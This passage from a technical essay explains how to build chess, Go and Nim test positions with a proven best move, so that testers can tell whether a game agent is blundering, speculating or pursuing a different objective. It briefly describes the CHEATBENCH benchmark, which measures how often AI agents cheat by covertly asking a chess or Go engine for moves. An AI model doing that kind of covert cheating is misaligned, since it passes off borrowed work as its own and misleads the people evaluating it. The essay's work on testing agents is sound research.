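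Playing the trap both times is harder to interpret. Leela's fine-tuned odds networks could play it both times because they learned to expect weak opponents. An agent that plays the draw both times may have searched too little for the new information to change its move, so Leela's 10,000-node recommendation matters.

An agent trained purely by self-play needs a different test, because it has no input that describes its opponent. AlphaZero's search uses the same network to choose moves for both sides. A tester could add a contempt setting, but the modified agent's choices would not explain the original's. Pairing the original agent with a weaker opponent would not help either, because it would still search the same position in the same way.

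Such an agent can nevertheless learn to set traps for copies of itself. If the copies miss the refutation in 70% of training games, the trap averages +0.4 on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1, while the draw is worth 0. The value network then learns to rate the trap above the draw, which is accurate for the training games but wrong for perfect play.

In principle, more training should remove these traps. Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, explain that if two learners adapting to each other's play converge, they must converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But this constrains play only in positions that arise at equilibrium, and a hand-built test position may not be one of them.

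The tester can instead play the trap and have the agent play the other side. If the agent misses the refutation, it probably also overlooked that reply when it chose the trap. If it finds the refutation, the search from the original position may have given that line too few visits, and a longer search should change the move.

### The case for ignoring the opponent

Speculation is risky because the agent may be wrong about its opponent. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* illustrates the trade-off with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing each option with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Against someone who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, always playing paper wins half the games and loses only a quarter. But it loses every game if the opponent switches to always playing scissors.

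*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a Fog of War chess program that follows the equilibrium approach and was deliberately built without a model of its opponent. In this variant, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Obscuro scored 97% in 100 games against people of varying strength and beat the top-ranked player by 16 games to 4.

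Zhang and Sandholm accept that Obscuro may do worse against weak players than a program designed to exploit them. In one endgame, Obscuro is slightly behind in material. It can sacrifice more for a chance to capture the enemy king, then choose at random between two bishop moves. This wins at once half the time against anyone, because the opponent cannot know which attack is coming, but it leaves Obscuro far behind if it fails. Against a much weaker player, Obscuro would probably do better to avoid the sacrifice and win slowly, so here the riskier move is the one chosen without regard to the opponent's skill.

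With a small probability, Obscuro also leaves its king open to a queen attack it cannot see and loses on the third move. Zhang and Sandholm don't count this as a mistake, because guarding against every hidden threat would make the program predictable and hurt it more elsewhere. A single losing move is therefore weak evidence of a mistake in a game with hidden information. A tester would have to compare how often the agent plays each move with how often an equilibrium player would.

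In ordinary chess and Go, both players can see the whole position, so a perfect player never needs to randomize and can always keep the position's game-theoretic value. Such a player can still exploit a weak opponent without risk by choosing, among equally good moves, the one that is hardest to answer. In Jansen's model, speculation is the better choice in every such tie, provided that the predictions about the opponent are right more than half the time. A player has to bet on a mistake only when choosing a move that gives up some of the position's value.

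## Where a known best move comes from

Jansen could be sure that his program's king move was the weaker one because he had a tablebase. A tester who calls one move the best needs the same certainty, which can come from searching a small game to its end, from a tablebase, from a formula, or from solving the separate parts of a position. Each of these methods proves which move is best if the software is correct. None of them works for most positions in chess and Go, where a tester can only rely on a strong engine.

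### Searching a whole game

Noughts and crosses is small enough to search completely. The standard method, *minimax*, works backwards from the final positions, as in the example tree. A program scores each final position +1 if X has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if O has won. A position with X to move then gets the highest score among the positions X can reach, and a position with O to move gets the lowest.

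Suppose the top row reads X, O, X and the middle row reads O, O, X. The bottom row is empty and X is to move.

| X's move | O's best reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom right | None, because X has completed the right-hand column | +1 |
| Bottom middle | Bottom right, which blocks that column | 0 |
| Bottom left | Bottom middle, which completes the middle column | −1 |

The position is therefore worth +1, and bottom right is the only best move.

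Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, labelled every legal position this way to train and test small language models. They also gave all rotations and reflections of a board the same identifier. Testers should do the same, because otherwise one position can appear up to eight times in a test set.

"Best" here means leading to the best result, so a tester who also cares how many moves the game takes has to include that in the scores, for instance by subtracting a little for each move played.

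The search grows very quickly with depth. With *b* legal moves in each position and *d* moves to the end, there are *b*ᵈ lines to check. *Alpha-beta search* gives the same answer but skips branches that cannot change it. In the best case, this halves the exponent (Husna, 2024, *Analyzing KataGo*), so for 30 legal moves and a depth of ten, the number of lines falls from 590 trillion to about 24 million, but chess games last much longer than ten moves.

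### How much of a game has a solution

A game can be "solved" in three different senses. *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games* (Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling, 2021) sets out the usual definitions.

A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if we know the result of the starting position under perfect play, even if we have no strategy that achieves it. Hex is the classic example. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. So the first player must have a win on every square board, but we can't derive the winning strategy from this argument.

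A game is *weakly solved* if we also have a strategy that guarantees this result from the start. Checkers is weakly solved, and its result is a draw. The strategy never loses, but it may still only draw after the opponent blunders into a lost position.

In a *strongly solved* game, such as noughts and crosses or Connect Four, we know the result of every legal position and how to achieve it. To use a knife-edge position, a tester needs to know this for at least the test position and every position one move later. A weak solution may not cover a position the tester sets up by hand.

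Ahmad and colleagues used a small version of Chinese checkers with a four-by-four board and three pieces a side. A solver enumerated all 320,320 states, of which 10,868 cannot arise in legal play. The rest divide equally into wins and losses for the first player, and whoever moves first wins from the starting position.

Ahmad and colleagues then turned the three definitions into measures of an agent's play. The ultra-weak measure is how often the agent reaches the correct result when it plays itself. For the weak measure, the agent plays against every possible sequence of replies, and the tester counts how many games end with the correct result. The strong measure covers every position in the game and checks both the agent's value estimate and its move. They note that an agent might always choose the best move without learning the correct values.

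An agent could score perfectly on the weak measure and still fail a knife-edge test, because its own play might never lead to the test position. The failure would be real, but it would be little evidence of how the agent performs in games from the normal start.

### Endgame tablebases

Chess is far too large to solve strongly, but its endgames are small enough. To build a tablebase, a program lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates. It then marks each position where the winning side can move to a marked position, and after that each position where every legal move by the losing side leads to a marked position. It repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

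Captures and promotions change the set of pieces, so the program first needs the tables for the endings they lead to. Once the new table is built, a separate check confirms that each entry agrees with the entries for the positions one move later.

The table for king and queen against king covers about 40,000 positions. With seven pieces there are about 424 trillion, and complete tables for them have existed since the 2010s. As of 2026, the eight-piece tables are still partial. Tablebases also don't account for castling, so a test position must not allow it.

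Even with a tablebase, the best move depends on what the tablebase counts. Suppose White has a king and queen against a king and rook, and can either take the rook or give check with the queen. The counts for one such position follow.

| White's move | Result | Moves to the next capture, pawn move or checkmate | Moves to checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the rook | Win | 1 | 3 |
| Give check | Win | 2 | 2 |

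Both moves lead to the same result. A table that counts moves to the next capture or pawn move ranks taking the rook first, but this delays checkmate by a move, so a table that counts moves to checkmate ranks the check first. An agent that takes the rook has made a mistake only if the standard is the fastest checkmate.

Counting to the next capture or pawn move has two practical advantages over counting to checkmate. The files for seven pieces take up 18.4 terabytes instead of 140. The count also fits the *fifty-move rule* that applied in Jansen's endgame, because each capture or pawn move restarts the fifty moves.

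Because of that rule, the board alone does not always determine the result. Suppose a win needs 30 more moves before the next capture or pawn move. It is still a win if the last capture or pawn move was 10 moves ago, but a draw if it was 25 moves ago. Some seven-piece wins need more than 500 moves, so the rule makes them draws even when the count starts at zero. A tester should therefore state the move count along with the position, and check whether the tablebase accounts for it.

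In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tables that give the number of moves to checkmate, but they counted as mistakes only moves that changed the outcome under perfect play. Moves that merely delayed a win therefore did not add to the error count. They left for later work the question of how often an agent that wins slowly would run into the fifty-move rule.

They also used the tables to estimate how far ahead an agent has to look, which they call *decision depth*. In a won position, this is the distance to checkmate with best play. In a drawn position that offers losing moves, it is the longest distance to checkmate after any of them. If one move loses in 9 plies and another in 31, the decision depth is 31. Testers can match knife-edge and control positions by decision depth, though it leaves out other sources of difficulty, such as how many wrong moves look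 attractive.

### Games with a formula

In some games, the best move can be calculated without a search or a database. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. *Impartial Games* uses Nim to test AlphaZero-type agents because a short calculation called the *nim-sum* identifies every winning move.

To find the nim-sum, we write the heap sizes in binary and add each column without carrying. A column with an odd number of 1s gives 1, and any other column gives 0. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5 the calculation looks like this.

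| | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heap of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heap of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is 010 in binary, which is 2. The player to move can win whenever the nim-sum is not zero, by making it zero. The opponent then has to change exactly one heap, which changes at least one column and makes the nim-sum nonzero again, and the first player can always return it to zero. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps returning the nim-sum to zero eventually takes the last counter.

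Here, the winning move must change only the twos column. In the heap of three, that turns 011 into 001, so the player takes two counters and leaves one. In the heap of four it would turn 100 into 110, and in the heap of five 101 into 111, both of which would require adding counters. Taking two counters from the heap of three is therefore the only winning move among the position's 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 legal moves.

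The other 11 moves lose, including some that look natural. Taking the whole heap of 3, for example, leaves heaps of 4 and 5. The opponent takes one counter from the larger heap to make them equal, then matches each move by taking the same number from the other heap until the counters run out.

With the formula, a tester can write as many positions as needed, even with dozens of heaps, and immediately know every winning move. Each heap offers at most one winning move. The number of winning moves in a won position is always odd, because it equals the number of heaps that, in binary, have a 1 in the leftmost nonzero column of the nim-sum.

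The formula only separates winning moves from losing ones. Nim has no draws and no margins of victory, so the formula treats all 11 losing moves alike, even if some would be harder for a real opponent to punish. The formula also assumes the usual rule that whoever takes the last counter wins. With a single heap of two, a player should take both counters under that rule, but only one if taking the last counter loses.

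The calculation extends to other *impartial games*, in which both players have the same moves available. Each position's value is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is not the value of any position reachable in one move. Suppose players may take only one or two counters at a time. An empty heap has value 0, a heap of one has value 1 and a heap of two has value 2. A player can move from a heap of three only to heaps with values 1 and 2, so its value is 0, and the pattern repeats. These values replace the heap sizes in the nim-sum.

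The theory of impartial games is not always enough to find the best move, because for some of these games, such as Node Kayles, nobody has a quick way to compute the values for large boards. A few games that are not impartial, such as Erdős-Selfridge-Spencer games between an attacker and a defender, have their own formulas.

### Go endgames that split into regions

Captures simplify a chess endgame, but a Go board stays large to the end. Müller found in *Decomposition Search* that alpha-beta search became impractical for Go endgames of about 15 moves. His own method solved endgames of more than 60 moves, provided they split into independent regions.

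As Husna describes it, the solver first identifies stones that the opponent can never capture, along with the territory they surround. The remaining undecided points form separate regions. The solver searches each region on its own, including lines in which one player moves there twice in a row, because the opponent may have played elsewhere in between. Finally, it works out how much each possible move improves the position and looks for the largest improvement.

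That improvement is the move's *incentive*. Müller and Li, in *Locally Informed Global Search for Sums of Combinatorial Games*, define it as the difference between a region before and after the move. If *G* is the region, *G*ᴮ the same region after a move by Black and *G*ᵂ after a move by White, and higher values favour Black, then

Black's incentive = *G*ᴮ − *G*
White's incentive = *G* − *G*ᵂ

White's difference runs the other way so that a larger incentive is better for whoever is moving.

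In the simplest case, one move settles each region. Suppose White is to move and there are three such regions, worth 8, 5 and 3 points to whoever plays there first. If White takes the largest, Black takes the 5 and White takes the 3, so White gains 6 points overall. If White starts with either of the others, Black takes the 8, White takes the remaining region, and White gains nothing overall. Suppose also that White is 5.5 points behind on the rest of the board. White then wins by half a point after starting with the largest region, but loses by 5.5 points after starting anywhere else.

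Real incentives are usually more complicated than a number of points. A move may gain a little at once and also threaten to gain much more, so its value may depend on what moves are available elsewhere. Two incentives can therefore be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other in every situation. But if one move's incentive is at least as good as all the others, it *dominates* them, and Müller and Li explain that this proves the move is optimal without searching the whole board.

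Otherwise, the solver has to compare the remaining candidates. Adding up the regions exactly soon takes too much memory. In Müller and Li's tests on small, randomly generated games, their program ran out of memory when it tried this with five regions. An alpha-beta search that discarded dominated moves could handle 13 regions, solving 100 such games in 772 seconds.

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used an exact solver to build a test for KataGo, starting with 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point with perfect play, so giving up a single point loses the game. Husna recounts that Berlekamp once beat a Japanese champion from an endgame position he had set up, then swapped sides and won again.

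Husna and Müller collected 497 more positions from the solver's play on some of these problems and from simplified versions of one problem. Of these, 470 had a dominating incentive, so the easy case for the solver is also the most common one, at least in puzzles designed to split up.

These positions have two standards for "best". A move is *incentive-optimal* if its incentive dominates those of the other moves, and *minimax-optimal* if it achieves the best possible result in the position. Every incentive-optimal move is also minimax-optimal, but some minimax-optimal moves have a weaker incentive. A tester who accepted only incentive-optimal moves would therefore count some winning moves as mistakes.

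The answers are exact only if the regions are independent. In the original problems, some boundaries were too loose for a program to prove them safe, so the solver needed modified versions with firmer boundaries. A *ko*, where the players could keep recapturing each other's single stones, can also connect regions, because the rules forbid immediate recapture and so a player first makes a threat elsewhere on the board.

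### When only an engine has checked the answer

Most interesting middlegame positions don't fit any of these methods. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they built *CHEATBENCH*, a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat. It includes 30 hard chess puzzles and 20 full-board Go positions from which the agent has to beat Stockfish or KataGo. The agent can find a way to ask an engine for help, which counts as cheating.

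The developers checked the positions with repeated engine searches and by replaying reference solutions. They describe this as "finite-search validation, not a proof of unique winning play". This is enough for their purpose, because an agent that gets help from the engine has cheated however many winning moves the position has. But a knife-edge test can't use a position with a second winning move.

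An engine's answer is not proof because it relies on estimates and a selective search, which may skip the one reply that changes the result. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search Solver* notes that ordinary Monte Carlo tree search can find the best move but cannot prove the value of a position.

Searching longer helps on average but does not remove the problem. In one of Husna and Müller's Go problems, which has a single winning move, KataGo was giving almost all its visits to a losing move after 25,600 visits. Repeating the search with the same network is not an independent check, because each run uses the same value estimates. A second engine with a different design is a better check, though both engines can miss the same move.

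Showing that a move is the *only* winning one is also harder than showing that it wins. An engine can sometimes prove a win, for example by following every possible defence to checkmate. But if it finds no win after another move, one may still exist. Suppose a position has 30 alternatives, and each has an independent 1% chance of being a win that the engine missed. The chance that at least one of them wins is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

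Testers can reduce this risk by choosing positions where the alternatives lose quickly. If the opponent can answer each alternative by forcing checkmate or reaching a tablebase position that settles the result, testers don't need to rely on the engine's evaluation. Other positions are doubtful because the only evidence against the alternatives is that the engine rates them much lower.

### What a tester can claim

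| Source of the answer | What the tester can claim about the best move | What the claim assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | No other legal move gives a better result | The program has the rules and scores right |
| Endgame tablebase | The same, and no other move is faster by the table's own count | No castling, and a stated count for the fifty-move rule |
| Formula | The move wins against any defence | The position follows the rules that the formula covers |
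| Go endgame solver | No other move gives a better result | The regions are independent |
| Strong engine | The engine found nothing better within its search budget | The engine's estimates are accurate |

When the best move has been proven, an agent that plays a worse one has made a mistake by the stated standard, however strong the agent is. The tester can then immediately investigate why.

When only an engine has checked the answer, the move labelled best may not be the best, especially if the agent is as strong as the engine. The test report should name the engine, its network and its search budget, and give the estimated gap between the best move and the next. If an agent chooses a different move, the tester should first have the engine search the position after that move for much longer. If the engine can't find a refutation, the tester should drop the position.

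## How to construct a test position

A test position needs a proven best move. The agent must lose enough by playing anything else, and the alternatives must differ in ways that help explain its choice.

### The value gap

Let *Q*ᵤ(*s*, *a*) be the value of move *a* in position *s* under objective *u*, if both sides play as well as they can afterwards. The value gap is

gapᵤ(*s*) = *Q*ᵤ(*s*, best move) − *Q*ᵤ(*s*, second-best move)

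This *Q*ᵤ is the true value of the move. The *Q* in the search formula is the agent's estimate of it, and the estimate can be wrong even when the gap is large.

The example tree has a different gap under each objective. The values below count a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Objective | A | B | C | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 5 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Result only | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Result only, with B removed | 1 | | −1 | 2 |

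A 4-point gap can't be compared with the gap between a win and a loss because the units differ, but a tester can ask whether each gap is large enough for the agent to act on. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero 800 simulations per move during training. Suppose the policy network assigns a probability of 25% to the better move and 75% to the worse one, with *k* = 1.5 as in the earlier tie-breaking example. After 800 simulations, the better move will have as many visits as the worse one only if the search rates it at least 0.053 higher on the scale from −1 to 1, so a smaller gap is a tie in practice.

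"As well as they can" also needs defining when the objective is not winning. If the agent is trying to score points, its opponent is presumably trying to deny them, but if the agent is trying to keep the game short, the opponent may not care how long it lasts. The value of a move can depend on the opponent's objective, so the tester has to state it.

### Why a large gap is not enough

Removing B rules out indifference, but an agent that plays C may still have overlooked Black's better reply, be gambling that Black will overlook it, or want to lose.

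Adding a move can separate an agent hoping for a mistake from one that wants to lose. Suppose White also has a move D that loses by 2 points whatever Black does. Since C would win if Black made a mistake, an agent hoping for one should still play C, while an agent that wants to lose should prefer D.

A *contrast position* applies this idea to any two objectives, *u* and *v*. Each must have its own best move, and each must lose a lot by playing the other's:

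*Q*ᵤ(*s*, *u*'s move) − *Q*ᵤ(*s*, *v*'s move) is large
*Q*ᵥ(*s*, *v*'s move) − *Q*ᵥ(*s*, *u*'s move) is large

The second condition is easy to forget. If *v* barely distinguishes the two moves, an agent with that objective might play either, so a correct move would not be evidence against *v*.

A good contrast position also has some moves that are bad under both objectives. An agent that merely makes mistakes should sometimes play those, whereas an agent pursuing *v* should not.

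### The procedure

1. List the candidate objectives, each precise enough to pick out a move. "Win by as many points as possible" qualifies. "Something other than winning" does not, because it fits almost any bad move.
2. Compute the best and second-best moves under each objective, using one of the exact methods where possible.
3. Keep the positions where the objectives favour different moves by a wide margin.
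4. Discard positions where the best move needs a long or difficult follow-up.
5. Build control positions of similar difficulty in which the objectives agree.
6. Add mirrored or rotated copies.
7. Write down which move each explanation predicts, then run the agent.

The fourth step matters because the value gap assumes perfect play afterwards, and the agent may not be capable of it. Suppose a chess move wins only if the agent then finds ten difficult moves in a row, and it has a 90% chance of finding each one. If it misses any, it loses. The agent will find all ten about 35% of the time, so the move is worth about 0.35 points to it, less than the 0.5 points from a safe draw. An agent that takes the draw has judged its own ability correctly, but the tester would wrongly record a failure to find the win.

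The Hex tests by Lovering and colleagues keep the follow-up short. In the simplest pattern, the *bridge*, either of two empty cells can connect a pair of Black's stones. White plays in one, and Black must immediately play in the other or lose. To generate many such boards, the experimenters placed the pattern at random, connected each player's stones to the relevant edges, and added just enough random stones to make the position legal. The same method would work for contrast positions, but the tester must solve each finished board again, because a random stone can easily create a second winning move.

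The wrong moves should also be easy to refute. Anderson and colleagues looked at chess positions with a single correct move and measured what share of the opponent's replies to the wrong moves were errors. People chose a wrong move more often when that share was larger, probably because a move that few replies can punish doesn't look like a mistake. The relationship reversed in positions with only one wrong move, and Anderson and colleagues could not explain why.

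### A contrast in Nim

With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 again, the nim-sum shows that the only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of three. Now suppose the rival objective is to collect as many counters as possible over the whole game, and the opponent is trying to do the same.

| Move | Under the usual rule | Counters collected with best play |
|---|---|---|
| Take two from the heap of 3 | Wins | 6 |
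| Take the heap of 5 | Loses | 8 |
| Take four from the heap of 5 | Loses | 7 |
| Take the heap of 4 | Loses | 7 |

If the agent takes the heap of 5, the opponent takes the 4 and the agent takes the 3, giving the agent 8 counters in total. The winning move leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5. The opponent then takes the 5, the agent takes the 4, and the opponent takes the last counter, so each side has 6.

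The contrast in this position is not especially sharp, because the collector's value gap is only one counter and it loses only two counters by playing the winning move. Heaps of 6, 9 and 14 give a sharper contrast. The only winning move there is to take one counter from the heap of 9, after which the collector ends up with 9 of the 29 counters, whereas taking the whole heap of 14 gets it 20.

Even then, the collector's value gap is still one counter, because taking 13 counters from the largest heap is only one worse than taking the whole heap. The small gap does no harm here, since both moves are good for collecting and lose the game, so the tester can count them together. The distance needs to be large only between the moves that serve different objectives.

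For a control, the tester needs heaps where the same move is best for winning and for collecting counters. With heaps of 1, 1 and 5, the agent should take the five under either objective. This leaves two heaps of 1, so the agent will also take the last counter. An agent that takes the five here but also takes the five from heaps of 3, 4 and 5 seems to be collecting counters rather than trying to win.

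The agent might also have a habit of emptying the largest heap. A collector can always get the best total that way, so an agent with this habit passes every control where the collector has a single best move. Heaps of 4 and 5 help test for this. The only winning move is to take one counter from the larger heap, and the collector ends up with five counters however many it takes from that heap, so taking one doesn't reduce its total. An agent that reliably takes one counter here can find a small winning move when collecting doesn't favor another move.

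### Matching the difficulty

A control is useful only if it is about as hard as the test. Anderson and colleagues measured difficulty by *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are outcome errors:

β = *b* / *n*

where *n* is the number of legal moves and *b* the number of errors. This is also the probability of making an error by picking a move at random.

The measure is crude, but it predicted human errors well. The data covered 24.6 million positions from online games, mostly between amateurs, and 880,000 from top tournaments. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, the weakest players erred less often at a given blunder potential than the strongest did in positions where the blunder potential was 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, erred more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

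Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict errors on a set of moves, half of which were errors. Its accuracy was 73% using blunder potential alone, 55% using the two players' ratings, and 53% using the time left. So if a tester compares an agent's error rates on two sets of positions without matching the sets for blunder potential, any difference may only reflect differences between the positions.

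A simple model shows how close the match has to be. Suppose that a player is *c* times as likely to pick any given correct move as any given wrong one. The error rate is then

*b* / (*c*(*n* − *b*) + *b*)

Anderson and colleagues found that *c* ≈ 15 fits the amateurs and *c* ≈ 100 fits the tournament players. Purely as an illustration, applying the model to Nim with *c* = 15 gives these rates.

| Heaps | Legal moves | Errors | Blunder potential | Error rate in the model |
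|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 (contrast) | 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 42% |
| 1, 1, 5 (control) | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 29% |
| 3, 3, 6 (control) | 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 42% |

With the first control, the model predicts a clear difference in errors even when the objective is the same, although the control looks well matched. The second control removes that difference. Its only winning move is to take the six, which also collects the most counters.

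Positions with equal blunder potential can differ in difficulty. Heaps of 3, 3 and 6 are probably still easier, because leaving two equal heaps is the first trick a Nim player learns. Anderson and colleagues found common chess positions in which stronger players erred more often than weaker ones. Speculative play doesn't explain this pattern, because the players had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up.

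Blunder potential also measured difficulty for humans, and different positions may be hard for a network. A safer way to match contrast and control positions is to test them on a second agent that has the same design and search budget but has trained only to win. If this agent solves both kinds of position equally often, they are about equally hard for a system of that kind. Matching positions by the probability that the original agent's policy network gives the best move is less safe. If that agent really is a collector, its network will have learned to avoid the winning move in exactly the contrast positions, so a low probability there would reflect the agent's objective rather than the position's difficulty.

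### Changing only the stakes

The best control is the test position itself with something changed off the board. The pieces, legal moves and tempting alternatives stay the same, and the only difference is how much the player loses by choosing the worse move.

In Go, the tester can create a knife-edge position by adjusting komi, the points added to White's score. Suppose the agent plays Black and exact play wins by 2.5 points with a komi of 6.5. A slack move that gives up 2 points still wins by half a point. If the tester raises komi by 2, exact play wins by half a point and the slack move loses by 1.5. For an agent playing White, the tester lowers komi instead.

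Two points is a natural size for the loss in this test. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* notes that almost every point on a finished board belongs to one player or the other, so taking one from an opponent changes the score difference by two.

The original version may not be as relaxed as it looks, because an agent that is unsure of the score should prefer a 2.5-point lead to a half-point lead. The model of Morandin and colleagues calculates the probability of winning from two quantities, the expected lead and a certainty β (which is different from blunder potential). In their tests on a 7×7 board, β was above 5 in positions near the end of the game. With β = 5, the probabilities are as follows.

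| Komi | Lead after exact move | Chance of winning | Lead after slack move | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.5 | Almost 100% | 2.5 | Almost 100% |
| 6.5 | 2.5 | Almost 100% | 0.5 | 92% |
| 8.5 | 0.5 | 92% | −1.5 | 0.1% |

At a komi of 6.5, the difference is 8 percentage points, or about 0.15 on AlphaZero's scale, well above the 0.053 that would change the move after 800 simulations in the earlier example. A tester who doesn't want the slack move to lower the agent's chance of winning should therefore use a komi of 4.5 and compare it with 8.5.

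A chess version uses the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after 100 half-moves (single moves by either player) without a capture or pawn move. Suppose one move lets White force mate in 5 and another lets White force mate in 12, both without captures or pawn moves. Mate in 5 takes 9 half-moves, and mate in 12 takes 23.

| Half-moves already on the counter | Mate in 5 arrives at | Mate in 12 would arrive at |
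|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 (win) | 23 (win) |
| 84 | 93 (win) | 107 (draw first) |

Any starting count from 78 to 91 would have this effect. At 84, the agent can waste three moves and still mate in time, so one later inaccuracy does not spoil the test. But every other move in the position must then take at least 9 moves to mate, or it would win too. The tester should check these conditions with a tablebase that takes the counter into account, because a single capture or pawn move resets the counter and may let the slower win succeed.

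The test should automatically end the game as a draw when the count reaches 100 half-moves, as AlphaZero's training did. Under FIDE's Article 9, a player has to claim the draw after 50 moves by each side, and the game ends automatically only after 75. If the opponent is a program that never claims, a mate in 12 still wins from a count of 84 half-moves.

### Whether the agent can detect the change

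A change in stakes tests the objective only if the agent can take it into account. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero's network for Go receives the positions of the stones and the colour to move, but not komi. Raising komi by 2 would not change the network's evaluation of any unfinished position. The search would apply the new komi only when it reached the end of a game and counted the score. If the agent kept playing the slack move because it had no information that the move now lost, the tester might wrongly conclude that it couldn't find the exact one.

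KataGo's network receives komi as an input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes a training run in which the program drew komi from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, cut off at three standard deviations. In 5% of cases, it used a standard deviation of 10 instead. Komi of 4.5 and 8.5 are therefore within the usual range, while a komi of 30 would be rare.

Later versions of KataGo may have been trained differently, so a tester should check how the particular network was trained. In the undated forum post *AI Training*, lightvector explains that KataGo chooses the komi it estimates to be fair and then varies it up or down, with a few deliberately unfair games. The KataGo release *Distributed Training* reworked the randomization to make it more consistent.

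KataGo's score term is another complication. The program adds the following to the usual 1 for a win or −1 for a loss:

0.4 · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / 19)

Here *x* is the final score difference, *x*₀ is the score that the network predicts before the search, and 19 is the width of the board. The weight was 0.5 for the first two days of the 19-day run and 0.4 after that. Near the predicted score, losing two points lowers the utility by about 0.03, while turning a win into a loss lowers it by 2. The exact move therefore always has slightly higher utility than one that gives up points. To test for indifference to points, one would have to set the weight to zero.

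SAI's network does not take komi as an input. Instead, the program adds komi to the network's estimate of the lead before it calculates the chance of winning. Changing komi therefore changes SAI's value estimates immediately, but its policy network gives every move the same probability as before. Morandin and colleagues trained SAI by branching off from games in progress and setting komi so that the new game looked even.

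*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) lists the fifty-move counter, the total number of moves and the last eight positions among the inputs to AlphaZero's chess network. A position set up by hand may lack this history. Missing history normally means that the game has just begun, which contradicts a counter of 84. The tester should therefore supply eight plausible positions with no captures or pawn moves between them and a total of at least 42 moves by each side, and use the same history and total in both versions.

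A network that receives the counter as an input may not have learned to use it. Before the main test, the tester can take a won position that needs many more moves to win and compare the agent's evaluations with the counter at 0 and at 98. If the evaluation barely changes, the agent is probably ignoring the counter, in which case the tester can't learn anything about its objective from the chess pair.

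### When a good move hides a better one

An agent that plays the slack move at low stakes and the exact move at high stakes may not have known the exact move all along. At low stakes, it may have stopped searching when it found the slack move, and looked for a better one only when higher stakes made that move look bad.

Psychologists call this problem in people the *Einstellung effect*, in which a familiar solution keeps someone from finding a better one. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* traces the effect to experiments with water jars.

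Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied the Einstellung effect in chess by giving players a problem with both a familiar solution and a better one. They also used a version without the familiar solution, to see whether players then found the better one. If a player misses the better move in the first version but finds it in the second, lack of skill is a poor explanation, and there is no reason to suppose that the player's goal changed.

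Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, changed the value of the familiar move instead. They tracked the eye movements of experts and novices solving problems in which the best move was in a different part of the board from the familiar one. In some problems, the familiar move was good but not best. Players who chose it kept looking at it, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. In others, it was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

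That comparison resembles the komi pair. The players who settled for the familiar move were presumably trying to find the best one, so their better choices at high stakes don't show that they were indifferent before.

Something similar can happen in a tree search. At low stakes, a slack move with a high prior probability and a value near 1 gets most of the visits, and the search may hardly examine the exact move. At high stakes, the slack move's value falls, and the agent plays well because the search now examines moves it had neglected at low stakes.

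To find out whether this happened, the tester can remove the tempting move, as in the other design. With an engine, the tester can do this without changing the board by forbidding the search to start with that move. Suppose the slack move is forbidden in the low-stakes Go position and the agent plays the exact move. This shows that the agent can find the move even when it is not at risk of losing. The tester should then compare the agent's estimates for the two moves in the ordinary search. If that search had already visited the exact move many times and rated it about equal to the slack one, indifference is the better explanation. If it had visited the exact move only two or three times and rated it poorly, the agent had not yet found it.

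### Copies and predictions

Mirrored and rotated copies show whether the agent's choice depends on its objective or on an incidental feature of the board layout. An agent whose objective is to collect counters should do so regardless of the order of the heaps, while a blind spot in the network may appear in some orientations but not others.

A Go board has eight orientations. In chess, Anderson and colleagues used four equivalent versions of each position. They reflected the board from left to right, or from top to bottom while swapping the colours, or did both. (The left-to-right reflection fails if either side can still castle.)

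Some of these copies may give the agent nearly identical input. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, AlphaZero flips the board both horizontally and vertically when Black is to move, so that the player to move is always at the bottom. This undoes the double reflection, and the network receives the original arrangement of pieces with a different colour input, so the four versions give it only two different arrangements. Even copies that do differ are variations on a single problem. Ten positions in eight orientations are therefore much weaker evidence than 80 separate positions, and the statistical comparison of the results has to allow for that.

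The last step before the test is to write down the predictions. If the policy network favours the slack move, the predictions for the Go pair, with komi of 4.5 and 8.5, might look like this.

| Explanation | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to points | Slack | Exact |
| Prefers narrow wins | Slack | Exact |
| Stops looking after finding a good move | Slack | Exact |
| Cannot find the exact move | Slack | Slack |
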